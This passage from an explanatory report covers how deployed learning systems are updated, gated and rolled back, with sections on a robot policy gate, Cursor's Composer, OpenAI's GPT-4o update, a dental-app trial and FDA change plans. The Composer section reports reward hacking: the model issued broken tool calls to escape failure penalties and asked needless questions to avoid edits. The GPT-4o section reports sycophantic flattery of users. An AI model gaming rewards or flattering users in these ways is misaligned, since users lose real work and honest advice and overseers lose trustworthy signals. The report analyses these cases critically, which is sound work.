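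The gate also let through updates that may have done harm. ROBO-COP adopted a new policy on six tasks, and it did better than the frozen policy on three and worse on the other three. Its weakest group was the three tasks that the original policy could do without help: two with bananas and one that involved finding the biggest fruit. ROBO-COP averaged 80.0% on these tasks, while the other two systems each averaged 89.3%. It had adopted updates on two of them, where its success rates were 18 and 14 points below the frozen policy's. An update has more room to worsen a policy that already works well, and a margin of 10 points allows a fairly large drop.

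However, each system had only one learning run per task, and the results varied even when the policies were identical. On the can-stacking task, ROBO-COP rejected both of its candidates, so it ended with the same policy as the frozen system, yet it scored 30 points higher. On the task of filling an empty bin, it never trained a candidate and scored 10 points lower. Without the block-sorting task, ROBO-COP's average lead over the frozen policy falls from 9.0 points to 4.0.

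The researchers also tried three tasks on physical robots, with 50 learning attempts and 20 test attempts for each.

| Task | ROBO-COP's decision | Frozen policy | ROBO-COP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup and tape | rejected the candidate | 40% | 40% |
| Pot with a lid | adopted the candidate | 35% | 70% |
| Mustard and carrots | didn't train | 40% | 40% |
| Average | | 38.3% | 50.0% |

The whole improvement comes from seven additional successes on one task. On the cup-and-tape task, the rejected candidate did little harm during its trial. The robot succeeded in 44% of its learning attempts, compared with 46% for the frozen policy. On the mustard-and-carrots task, the researchers also tested a forced update deployed without a check, which succeeded only 20% of the time. These results all favour ROBO-COP, but 20 test attempts are too few to measure the size of the benefit.

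### What restoring the old policy leaves behind

Restoring a policy's parameters doesn't restore everything that changed while its replacement was in use. In ROBO-COP, the main problem is the saved notes. If a candidate repeatedly drops a red block during its trial, the system may save advice to pick up red blocks with a scripted motion instead. After the software rejects the candidate, the orchestrator would still follow that advice, even if the incumbent can pick up the block easily. Because the orchestrator would no longer use the policy to pick up red blocks, the system would collect no evidence that the advice was wrong.

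The same thing can happen after a successful update. Advice based on the old policy's failures could keep the orchestrator from using a skill that the new policy has learned.

ROBO-COP therefore revises its notes after every adoption or rejection. It changes references to the candidate so that they name the policy in service. It keeps any advice against using the policy, because the problem may still exist, but marks it as unverified so that later attempts can test it again. Both systems that updated their policies used this revision, so the experiment doesn't show how much it helped.

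The revision also has a gap. If the orchestrator uses a candidate in fewer than five attempts, ROBO-COP discards the candidate but leaves the notes as they are, so any advice from those attempts could affect how the orchestrator uses the incumbent.

Notes can greatly reduce performance even when the policy never changes. The system with the frozen policy succeeded in 61% of its attempts while learning to sort blocks, but its performance declined towards the end. In the tests, which started with the notes it had saved by then, it succeeded in only 6%. Rolling back the policy couldn't have fixed this, because there was no other policy to return to. The operator would have needed to restore an earlier copy of the notes.

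A rejected candidate can also influence later ones through the training data. ROBO-COP keeps recording during a trial, and skills the candidate performed successfully may become training examples. Two automatic checks filter these examples, but if they accept a bad one, it stays in the data after the candidate is rejected.

Qin and colleagues report a similar side effect. The learning program's internal check compares each retrained network's reward with the stored reward of an earlier version. Their rollback restored the network but not this stored reward, so the program could compare new networks with a version no longer in service. They accepted the problem and didn't measure its effect. To avoid it, an operator would have to save the policy together with everything the software uses to train, evaluate or direct it.

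### Faults that every version shares

A gate or rollback rule that compares versions can't reveal a fault that all the versions share. Qin and colleagues found two such faults in their own system.

A safety layer checked every movement before the robot made it. An early version of the paper reported no safety violations, but the researchers later discovered that they had placed a forbidden zone in the middle of the robot's working area. Whenever the arm came near this zone, the layer cancelled the whole movement. When the researchers deliberately sent unsafe commands, the layer prevented at least 98% of violations on the five tasks with one arm. However, the robot completed none of the six tasks, including the peg task, which it had completed 2% of the time without the layer. An automatic gate that counted only violations would have approved this robot even though it barely moved. The layer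 wasn't active during the experiment with damaged policies, so it didn't affect those results.

The other fault was the schedule for switching between the four networks. Control passed to the next network after a fixed time, even if the current one had just inserted the peg, and the next network often pulled it out. In a separate comparison, four networks on this schedule reached a peak success rate of 3.3%, while a single network with the same total training reached 95.0%. When the researchers let whichever network had inserted the peg keep control, the four-network system's success rate rose to 26.7%.

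Every candidate used the same schedule, so comparing candidates could not have exposed the scheduling fault. The automatic safeguards caught neither this fault nor the misplaced zone. Qin and colleagues found the fault by testing a different design and the misplaced zone by reading the code.

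## Cursor's coding model, updated from user feedback every few hours

Cursor is a code editor whose users help train its AI model as they work. The model, Composer, reads a programmer's files, runs commands and edits code in response to written requests. Cursor's March 2026 post *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company turns users' reactions into reward and releases a new version as often as every five hours. MSN changed its news policy every five minutes, but that policy only picked from stories the editors had supplied, whereas Composer writes code that people may put into their own products.

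Composer is a large language model that fits the definition of a policy. The situation is the request, the code and the session so far, and the action is the next piece of text or the next command. Cursor is the operator, and the programmers are the end users.

### An earlier loop for code suggestions

Cursor first built a loop of this kind for Tab, a smaller model that predicts a programmer's next edit and offers it as a suggestion. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified version: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If users would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

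0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by making only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance.

The training method, a policy gradient, makes actions that earned a high reward more likely and actions that earned a low reward less likely. It needs *on-policy* data, meaning records of actions chosen by the version being trained. Every update makes the old records out of date, so Cursor has to release each version to get data for the next. With over 400 million requests a day, one cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours.

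The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them. A model can raise its acceptance rate just by making fewer suggestions, but here the number of accepted suggestions stayed about the same, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. If users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 30 of 79 and reject 49 instead of 70. The post on Tab doesn't describe any test that a new version had to pass before release. Going without one may be tolerable for a model whose mistakes programmers can ignore by continuing to type.

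### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer's cycle has a similar design, with a test before each release:

1. Software in the editor records how users respond to the current version. Each cycle draws on billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.
2. Other programs convert these responses into rewards.
3. The training program uses the rewards to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.
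4. Cursor runs the updated model on a set of tests to check for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the new version and starts collecting responses to it.

Before this live training starts, Cursor trains Composer on simulated tasks. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which provides computing infrastructure for Composer, explains that simulation lets the model attempt the same task 16 or 128 times, so the training program can compare good attempts with bad ones. A real user's request gets only one attempt, so the live signal is noisy and each update needs a large batch of data. The advantage of live training is that it includes the programmer, whom Jackson and colleagues consider much harder to simulate than a computer.

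Microsoft's and Google's services could estimate a candidate policy's reward from old exploration records. That would hardly work for Composer, because its sessions can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, each with its own probability ratio, and these ratios are multiplied together. If a new version made every token in a 10,000-token session 0.1% more likely, that session would count about 22,000 times as much as before.

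Cursor's gate relies on test suites instead, including its own CursorBench. According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), CursorBench's tasks come from real coding sessions by Cursor's engineers. The median task requires changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used public tests, and the instructions are much shorter and vaguer. Cursor also tests how a model interprets ambiguous requests, follows instructions and handles interruptions.

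A private test is informative only if the model hasn't seen the answers. Cursor's Lee Robinson, in a talk summarised in *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), said that Cursor keeps the codebase behind most of these tasks out of training. But Cursor disclosed in *Introducing Grok 4.5* that an earlier copy of the codebase had accidentally entered the training data for that model, which was trained jointly with SpaceX's AI business. This gave Grok 4.5 an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench. Cursor doesn't report the same problem with Composer, but a similar accident there would weaken the gate without causing a visible failure.

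For Composer 1.5, Jackson and colleagues report three improvements from A/B tests. The measure of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. These results are encouraging but hard to interpret, because the post omits sample sizes, margins of error and the number of five-hourly updates the tests covered. If the percentages are relative, a 3.13% fall would reduce the share of follow-up messages that were dissatisfied from, for example, 10% to about 9.7%.

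### Who decides that a version is good enough

Jackson and colleagues don't say whether a person approves each release. Cursor deploys a version "if the results are good", but either a program or an engineer reviewing the results four or five times a day could make that decision. They also don't say how large a regression has to be to block a release, and they don't describe an automatic rollback.

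Rollback would also make some of this loop's training data less useful. Responses to a withdrawn version would no longer be on-policy for the version that replaced it, so Cursor would have to discard them or accept a less reliable update. Cursor could instead correct the fault in the next version, but users would then have to work with the faulty one for several more hours.

Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, later told Sequoia Capital that Cursor was shipping new versions "continuously every few hours". He wanted to shorten the cycle at first, but expected to lengthen it later as Composer took on longer tasks. Dzhulgakov added that a model needs to meet a higher standard before live training, because a strange answer then affects a real user instead of only wasting computing time. Cassano wouldn't describe the reward signal used in training when the interviewer asked about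 it, so users still don't know exactly which of their reactions count, or how much.

Robinson described A/B tests between versions, ratings and comments from users, and reports from Cursor's own engineers. AI agents also monitor training runs and can page a researcher when something interrupts one. Detecting an interrupted run is a different problem from detecting a model that trains smoothly towards the wrong goal. The summary of the talk mentions neither an approval step nor a rollback.

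SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor's parent company on 14 August 2026, according to the Chinese news report *Cursor更名Grok Build* (凤凰网, 2026). At the end of November it renamed the product Grok Build (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*). According to the earlier announcement of Grok 4.5, Composer 2.5 would remain available, and the new model's training data included trillions of tokens of Cursor data, among them users' interactions with code and tools. Neither that announcement nor Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* mentions updates from live feedback every few hours, so it is unclear whether those updates continued after the purchase.

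### How Composer earned reward without doing the work

*Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases from Composer's live training.

The first involved tool calls, the commands that Composer issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to issue an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task, so it never received the negative reward for failing.

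Suppose users give Composer 100 tasks. It can complete 90% of the 60 easy ones and 25% of the 40 hard ones, and it earns 1 for each success and −1 for each failure.

| | Attempts every task | Breaks the tool call on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 64 | 54 |
| Failures that count | 36 | 6 |
| Average reward, broken calls discarded | 0.28 | 0.80 |
| Average reward, broken calls counted as failures | 0.28 | 0.08 |

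With the original rule, the average reward nearly triples while users get ten fewer tasks done. A rollback rule triggered by a fall in this average would not have fired, and a deployment gate based on it would have selected the cheating version. Cursor fixed the problem by treating broken tool calls as negative examples. With that change, the same behaviour lowers the average in the table to 0.08, so training discourages it and a rollback rule could detect it.

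In the second, subtler case, part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, which Jackson and colleagues don't specify, the incentive to avoid editing never reversed. Without intervention, the rate of editing would have fallen steeply.

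Tab's simplified reward also gives 0 for doing nothing. That suits a tool that interrupts people with suggestions they didn't request, but it suits Composer less well because its users have asked for the work.

A second invented example shows what different measurements would reveal. Of 100 requests, 70 are safe and 30 are risky. Users keep 90% of the edits made for safe requests and 40% of those made for risky ones. A kept edit earns 1, a rejected edit earns −1, and a question earns 0.

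| | Edits every time | Asks a question on risky requests |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Share of edits that users keep | 75% | 90% |
| Edits kept | 75 | 63 |
| Requests that lead to an edit | 100% | 70% |

The reward rises again, so a rollback rule based on it wouldn't trigger. Switching to the share of edits that users keep wouldn't help, because that share rises even more. Cursor's A/B tests used a similar measure, although the post doesn't specify whether it divided kept edits by the number of edits or the number of requests. Only the last two rows of the example show that users are getting less work done.

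Jackson and colleagues say they caught the problem "through monitoring", and their post includes a chart of Composer's edit percentage over time. They don't say who was watching that percentage, or how many versions Cursor released before anyone noticed. Cursor then changed the reward function. Restoring an earlier version without changing the reward would have helped only briefly, since further training would probably have produced the same behaviour again.

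The tests before release apparently didn't catch the drift, and one of Cursor's tests might have favoured it. *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes an "eager editing" test, which checks how the model responds to questions when it should leave the code alone. A model that rarely edits anything would tend to do well on that test. It should do worse on other tests, but if each update makes only a small difference, a gate that combines many scores could miss the change.

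### Whether real users expose cheating sooner

Jackson and colleagues concede that live training gives a model more to exploit, because every step from data collection to reward can contain a loophole. But they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done, and when the model fails to help them, each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

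Some of Cursor's other evidence supports this. Robinson reported that models searched a project's history, or copies of the test on the internet, for the answer to a test problem. This can't work when a programmer asks for a feature nobody has written yet. Cassano said that a model can sometimes detect that it is in a simulated environment and then use tricks that work only there. Training on real sessions removes the difference between the training environment and real use.

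The two published cases are weaker support. In the first, a user whose task failed may well have been annoyed, but the training program had discarded the example. In the second, the reward let Composer avoid risky edits, and staff discovered this from a separate measurement. Staff can make such discoveries in a simulation too. While training Composer 2 on simulated tasks, Cursor's researchers noticed that the model had begun to write long passages of reasoning in code comments, or to use only the terminal. They added rewards to correct such behaviour before users encountered it. Jackson and colleagues give no detection times for either setting, so their examples can't show which one exposes cheating sooner.

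Cursor's argument also depends on the reward truly capturing what users want. If it does, Cursor writes, then raising the reward leads to a better model by definition. Reward hacking happens when it doesn't. Users can correct only the faults they notice, and Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. A programmer may keep an edit that works and discover months later that it contains a security hole, by which time Composer may already have been rewarded for the edit.

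Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent but clearer as Composer works on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished result. That should make some forms of cheating harder. They are also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which could make cheating easier because each version would have fewer users to discover its faults.

### A release that people approved

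Human approval can fail for much the same reason. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, after a review in which people made the final decision. The new version was *sycophantic*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

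The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the ratings probably made the problem worse.

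OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about the model's behaviour before the launch:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests | Generally good, but none of the tests used for deployment decisions measured sycophancy |
| A/B tests with a small number of users | The users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |

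OpenAI had to decide whether the testers' unease justified holding back a model with good scores. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". An automatic gate based on the first two checks would also have launched it. The human reviewers also knew about the testers' doubts, but they gave more weight to the numbers.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI then monitored internal signals and user feedback for two days. Users widely reported that the model flattered them excessively and even supported delusions and destructive ideas, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model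 with each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began returning all users to the previous version. This took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

Users exposed the fault within days, which is consistent with Cursor's argument, but only after other users had approved of the same model in the A/B tests. The slower release schedule also made the cause easier to find. OpenAI had one recent update to suspect and one previous version to restore. In the two days OpenAI spent monitoring, Cursor's loop could have produced nine or ten versions, each trained on reactions to the one before.

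OpenAI's remedies gave human judgement more weight. It promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to:

- add tests for sycophancy to the deployment process
- take hands-on testing more seriously
- let volunteers try some updates before launch
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations

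These promises would be hard to keep in a five-hour loop. A week-long trial with volunteers would delay more than 30 versions of Composer. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, also says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Cursor can't measure long-term satisfaction with a version that is in service for only a few hours, but it could measure satisfaction across a series of versions and change the reward if users became less satisfied.

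### What rollback could not undo

Rollback couldn't help someone who had already followed bad advice from ChatGPT, for example by sending an angry message, leaving a job or stopping a medicine. OpenAI mentioned risks involving mental health, emotional over-reliance and dangerous behaviour. It also said it had not fully recognised how many people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

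OpenAI doesn't estimate how many people the update harmed. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, so if one in a million had acted on seriously bad advice, that would have been 500 people. An A/B test with 100,000 users would have had only about a 10% chance of including one such case, and that case would not have shown up in the average rating.

Neither of OpenAI's accounts describes an attempt to contact people who had received sycophantic advice. Contacting them would have been difficult, because OpenAI would have had to identify the harmful conversations, and many people might not want it to search theirs. A general notice to everyone who had used the updated model would have been simpler. OpenAI hadn't announced the update beforehand because it expected the change to be subtle. A user who suddenly received warm praise for a business plan had little reason to suspect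 that the model had changed and the plan was no better than before.

OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory feature, which carries information from one conversation to another, sometimes made the effects of sycophancy worse. Like the robots' saved notes, these memories could remain after the rollback, so some effects may also have persisted. OpenAI doesn't say whether it checked the memories.

Composer's mistakes are often easier to reverse, because programmers normally use version-control software that keeps earlier copies of their code. But they first need to know which edits to distrust, and by then they may have written other code that depends on those edits. If they have already released a faulty edit to their customers, restoring the old code won't recover deleted records or make leaked passwords secret again. The people affected may never have used Cursor, so Composer's reward would not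 have reflected their reactions.

Cursor could make repairs easier by recording which version of the model wrote each edit, much as Microsoft's Decision Service recorded which policy had made each choice. A product name such as "Composer 1.5" isn't precise enough, because Cursor may have released several versions under that name in a single day. Jackson and colleagues don't say whether Cursor records the version.

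## Oralytics: a learning algorithm left to run unattended in a dental-health trial

Oralytics is a phone app that prompts people to take better care of their teeth. In a clinical trial that ran from September 2023 to July 2024, an algorithm learned when to send the prompts and replaced its own policy every week. The researchers, most of them at Harvard and the University of California, Los Angeles, designed the trial so that nobody would need to adjust the algorithm partway through. They saved the probability and random seed used for each decision so that they could reconstruct it later.

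### How the algorithm chose

*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of 79 participants from UCLA's dental clinics, who joined gradually and took part for 70 days each. Everyone received an electric toothbrush with sensors. Twice a day, or 140 times per person, the algorithm decided whether to send a prompt, such as feedback on recent brushing or news that the person had won a gift.

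The algorithm's inputs were the time of day, how well the person had brushed over the past week, how many prompts they had received, and whether they had opened the app the day before. The reward was a brushing score in seconds, minus a penalty for prompting someone who had already received many prompts, since people who get too many may start to ignore them.

From these data, the algorithm estimated how much a prompt would raise the reward and how uncertain that estimate was. It used a form of *Thompson sampling*, in which a prompt with an estimated 90% chance of helping is sent with probability 0.9. The Oralytics version kept every probability between 0.2 and 0.8, so the data would always include times when a prompt was sent and times when it wasn't. This also limited how much damage a bad policy could do and how far the algorithm could correct one. If prompts had been useless for everyone,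 the algorithm would still have sent each person about 28 of a possible 140.

Every Sunday morning, the algorithm recalculated its policy from all the records so far, and the new policy replaced the old one. This happened roughly 40 times over ten months. Trella and colleagues don't describe any test that a new policy had to pass first.

All participants shared one policy, because 140 noisy decisions are too few to learn a good policy for each person. The researchers had limited data for designing the algorithm, including a study of 32 people described in *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions*. Simulations before the trial favoured pooling everyone's data. In later simulations based on the trial itself, pooling gave an average brushing score of 69.7 seconds, only 0.3 seconds more than separate policies. Pooling also meant that a faulty record from one person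 could affect everyone's policy.

### Why the researchers ruled out ad hoc changes

The US National Institutes of Health, which funded the trial, requires researchers to register a trial's design in advance. The algorithm was part of the treatment in this trial, so if someone changes it halfway through, other scientists can't tell exactly which treatment produced the results or repeat it.

Human changes to the policy can be ruled out even though it changes itself every week, because the weekly changes follow a rule that the researchers wrote down beforehand. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team recalculated the model after each update from the stored data and confirmed that it matched the logs. A change based on an engineer's hunch that people were getting too many prompts could not be checked this way.

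Acting on such a hunch would also complicate the statistics, because the inverse propensity estimator needs the probability of each prompt, and researchers would no longer know it. Poor records can cause the same problem without any human override. In HeartSteps, an earlier trial that encouraged physical activity, the algorithm sometimes used an estimate of a participant's recent step count because the data arrived late. The system didn't save the estimates, and the true counts later overwrote them, so researchers couldn't reconstruct some of the algorithm's decisions.

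This is a strong argument against undocumented changes, but a weaker one against all changes. During MiWaves, a related trial of an app to help young adults reduce their cannabis use, developers found that the algorithm was getting the time of day wrong. They corrected and tested it, gave it a new version number, and deployed it while the study was running. Researchers could still match each decision to the version that made it, but participants had now received treatment from two different algorithms.

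A change made because the results are disappointing is harder to justify, since results also vary by chance. But leaving a poor policy in place is worse for current participants, while the cleaner evidence mostly benefits future patients. That trade-off may be acceptable for toothbrushing prompts, but it would be much harder to accept for a drug.

### What happened when something failed

The researchers wrote three fallbacks before the trial. These are part of *algorithm fidelity*, which *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) defines as protecting participants from the algorithm's mistakes and keeping the data useful for research.

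**If a phone couldn't get a new schedule, it followed the last one it had.** Each morning, the system scheduled prompts for the rest of the person's time in the trial, and the app downloaded the schedule when the person opened it. The system used up-to-date information to decide on the current day's prompts. For the rest of the schedule's first two weeks, it used the same policy, but with the latest known brushing record and the assumption that the person hadn't opened the app. After that, it scheduled each possible prompt with probability 0.5.

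**If the system couldn't build a schedule, it decided whether to send each prompt at random, with probability 0.5**, ignoring both the policy and the person's data. SmartChoices also falls back to a default when its policy fails, but Oralytics chose randomly with a known probability, which kept the records useful.

**If data were missing or malformed, the algorithm left them out of the update.** It stored the affected record and learned from the others.

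An earlier policy could be used only through the schedule saved on a participant's phone. A schedule downloaded on Saturday came from the policy that Sunday's update replaced. The phone used the old policy because it hadn't received the new one, not because anyone had found the new one to be worse, so this wasn't a rollback. Phones also kept old schedules without any fault when people didn't open the app, so the least engaged participants had the oldest policies. A real rollback would have been delayed in the same way, since a bad policy's schedule would have stayed on each phone until its owner next opened the app.

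MiWaves also had a rule that if an update failed completely, the algorithm would keep using the latest working policy. One update failed this way when the computer ran out of memory. After the restart, the algorithm used the policy from before the crash, and it updated successfully the next day. This wasn't a rollback either, because MiWaves had never used the unfinished policy.

### The faults in the log

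Trella and colleagues list the following faults. The original log dates some of the November and December faults to 2024, but the trial had ended by then, so the table gives 2023 as their assumed year.

| Date | Fault | Participants affected each day | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Couldn't read the algorithm's database | 1 | Probability 0.5 |
| 16–17 November | Algorithm's service went down | 23 | Saved schedule |
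| 17 November | Couldn't read the database | 1 | Probability 0.5 |
| 25–30 November | Couldn't get data on app use | 1 | Left out of update |
| 15–16 December | Couldn't get data on app use | 1 | Left out of update |
| 24–25 January 2024 | Algorithm's service went down | 24 | Saved schedule |
| 21 February | Couldn't read the database | 5 | Probability 0.5 |

Software detected these faults and emailed the engineers. Both outages began and ended between two Sunday updates, so any phone that had downloaded a schedule since the last update was still using the current policy, but with older information. The saved schedule or the random choice replaced normal decisions on a total of 101 participant-days, just under 2% of all participant-days.

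Trella and colleagues argue that, without the fallbacks, these faults would have required ad hoc changes to the algorithm. That is plausible, but people still had to repair the system. Engineers restarted the service after each outage. They traced the November problem with app data to a limit on requests per minute, which the system had exceeded as more people joined. They then found a more efficient way to request the data. They restarted the database after each failure but did not find the cause.

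### Faults the alarms missed

Staff found one fault on a dashboard they checked every day, which showed that very few participants had any prompts scheduled. The algorithm was working correctly, but the program that passed its schedules to the phones hadn't waited long enough to receive them and had sent some people blank schedules. A phone couldn't fall back on a saved schedule if a blank one had replaced it. Engineers fixed the fault on the next business day.

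The researchers lost more data to other problems than to anything in the log. An engineering fault made the system save data incorrectly for seven of the 79 participants, so Trella and colleagues analysed only 72. In *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors*, Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues (2026) excluded ten people because synchronisation problems had made the app send them messages outside their 70 days. The two groups may overlap.

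The most widespread problem was that many prompts arrived too late. Gullapalli and colleagues found that participants brushed their teeth before the prompt arrived in 47.6% of the 1,808 half-day periods that included both. The app timed its prompts using the usual brushing times that participants gave before the trial, and it never updated those times. Trella and colleagues say the prompts went out an hour before the usual brushing times, but Gullapalli and colleagues report that they went out at those times, which would help explain why so many were late.

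The late prompts didn't trigger an alarm because every part of the software worked as its designers intended. The delay probably made learning harder, since a prompt can't improve brushing that has already happened. Rollback would not have helped, because every version of the policy used the same prompt times.

### Whether the algorithm learned

Trella and colleagues tested whether the algorithm had really learned when prompts were useful. They examined 16 situations, each a combination of the four things the algorithm considered. For each situation, they reran the algorithm in 500 simulated trials in which a prompt made no difference in that situation. If the estimates in the real trial moved further from zero than the simulated ones, chance was an unlikely explanation for them.

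They highlight three results:

| Situation | What the algorithm's estimates suggested | Is chance a likely explanation? |
|---|---|---|
| Evening, poor recent brushing, few recent prompts, app not opened | A prompt helps | No |
| Morning, good recent brushing, more recent prompts, app opened | A prompt doesn't help | No |
| Morning, poor recent brushing, more recent prompts, app not opened | A prompt helps | Yes |

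In the last case, the estimated benefit tended to rise over the trial, so someone watching a chart of it could easily have believed the algorithm was learning.

The results are reasonable evidence that the algorithm learned something, but they don't show that it improved anyone's brushing. Trella and colleagues left the main analysis, on the effect of the prompts, for separate work. All participants had the learning algorithm, so there was no fixed-policy group to compare them with directly. The simulations also assumed that a prompt never makes brushing worse.

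### If the results had been poor

None of the fallbacks responded to poor results, so a policy that ran without errors but sent messages at the wrong moments would not have triggered one. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) limits its monitoring of learning failures to those with technical causes, such as malformed data. It excludes those caused by, for example, bad starting assumptions or a change in the population.

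According to the trial's public registration, *Micro-Randomized Trial to Optimize Digital Oral Health Behavior Change Interventions (DCBI)*, the algorithm would itself send fewer prompts if the data suggested they had no effect or a negative one. But this correction relied on the same model and reward that had produced the poor policy.

A rollback triggered by low brushing scores would probably have worked badly in such a small trial. The average score was about 69 seconds, and a typical person's scores had a standard deviation of about 62 seconds, partly because nearly half of them were zero. Twenty-four active participants would produce 336 scores a week. Even if these were all independent, a rule that compared each week with the previous one and had a 5% false-alarm rate would detect a 10% fall only about 40% of the time. It would also produce about two false alarms over 40 weeks. As with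 Composer, restoring an earlier policy would have helped only briefly, because the next Sunday's update would have learned from the same full history.

Trella and colleagues wrote in their paper on fidelity that researchers can validate an online algorithm only after the trial. This is nearly true for a trial with as little data as Oralytics, but not as a general rule, since Microsoft's Decision Service estimated the performance of its policies while they were running.

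Staff still had some control. They checked how many prompts each person was getting and contacted the engineers if the number was too high or too low, and the engineers could restart the system and repair faults. The participants had agreed to take part and to let the researchers record their brushing, whereas most readers of a news site are not asked for this kind of consent. But a copy of the trial's October 2022 registration on mayo.trials.co lists no data monitoring committee, which would oversee participants' safety during the trial. It also indicates that the trial did not study a medical device regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration, which has its own rules for changes to medical software.

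The researchers made their larger changes between trials. In a follow-up trial that was still under way in 2026, the algorithm learns when each person usually brushes and schedules prompts shortly before. It now sends each prompt with probability 0.5, which was only a fallback in the first trial, rather than learning whether to send it. Among the first 20 people to finish, 59% of brushing sessions came within three hours after the scheduled time; 49% would have done so if the app had used the times people gave at the start.

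## US medical-device rules: approving future changes in advance

Oralytics replaced its policy about 40 times in ten months. In the United States, the manufacturer of a regulated medical device normally needs new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has also let the FDA authorise a set of future changes in advance.

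Advance approval could benefit software such as ContaCT, which fits the definition of a policy because it examines brain scans and alerts a specialist if it suspects a blocked artery. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, report that it detected 87% of blockages (its *sensitivity*) and correctly cleared 89% of scans without one (its *specificity*). Training it on more scans might improve both figures, but the FDA had only authorised "locked" algorithms, which don't change after approval. AI devices on the market were still locked when the FDA issued its guidance on advance approval in December 2024, according to the trade publication Healthcare Dive.

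### One authorisation for several versions

Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act allows a manufacturer to submit a *predetermined change control plan* along with its device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the changes described in the plan without applying again. EU law makes a similar allowance for foreseen changes.

Many devices reach the US market because they are "substantially equivalent" to an existing device, the predicate. For these, the U.S. Code's *Predetermined change control plans for devices* requires that the device be safe and effective even without the planned changes, and that it remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. For devices that need full approval, only the first condition applies. A manufacturer therefore can't get a weak first version authorised by promising that later training will improve it.

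The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan for an AI device should contain. The current version, issued in August 2025, has the same three-part structure. Brown and Szewczyk note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025) that the guidance also explains when a change still requires a new application.

The guidance only makes recommendations, and plans are optional, but once the FDA has authorised a plan, the manufacturer must follow it. Selling a device after departing from the plan would generally be illegal, and the FDA could seize the device or seek a court order.

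The FDA and the manufacturer may revise a plan several times before agreeing on it. In the transcript of an FDA webinar, *Final Guidance* (2025), an attendee who had been through the process described repeated rounds of edits with the review team.

### What a plan contains

The December 2024 guidance divides a plan into three parts:

- **Description of modifications.** The manufacturer lists a limited number of specific changes and the reason for each. It states whether software or people will make them, whether every device will get the same update or each hospital its own, and how often updates will happen. The frequency can range from less than once a year to continuous.
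- **Modification protocol.** For each change, the manufacturer explains how it will collect data, what will trigger retraining, which tests the new version must pass, and how it will release and monitor the update. It must keep the test data separate from the training data.
- **Impact assessment.** The manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change on its own, then considers how the changes affect one another and what they do in combination.

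One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive-care software that monitors signals such as heart activity and blood pressure, and sounds an alarm when a patient is becoming unstable. The device's plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as the model's sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original device's.

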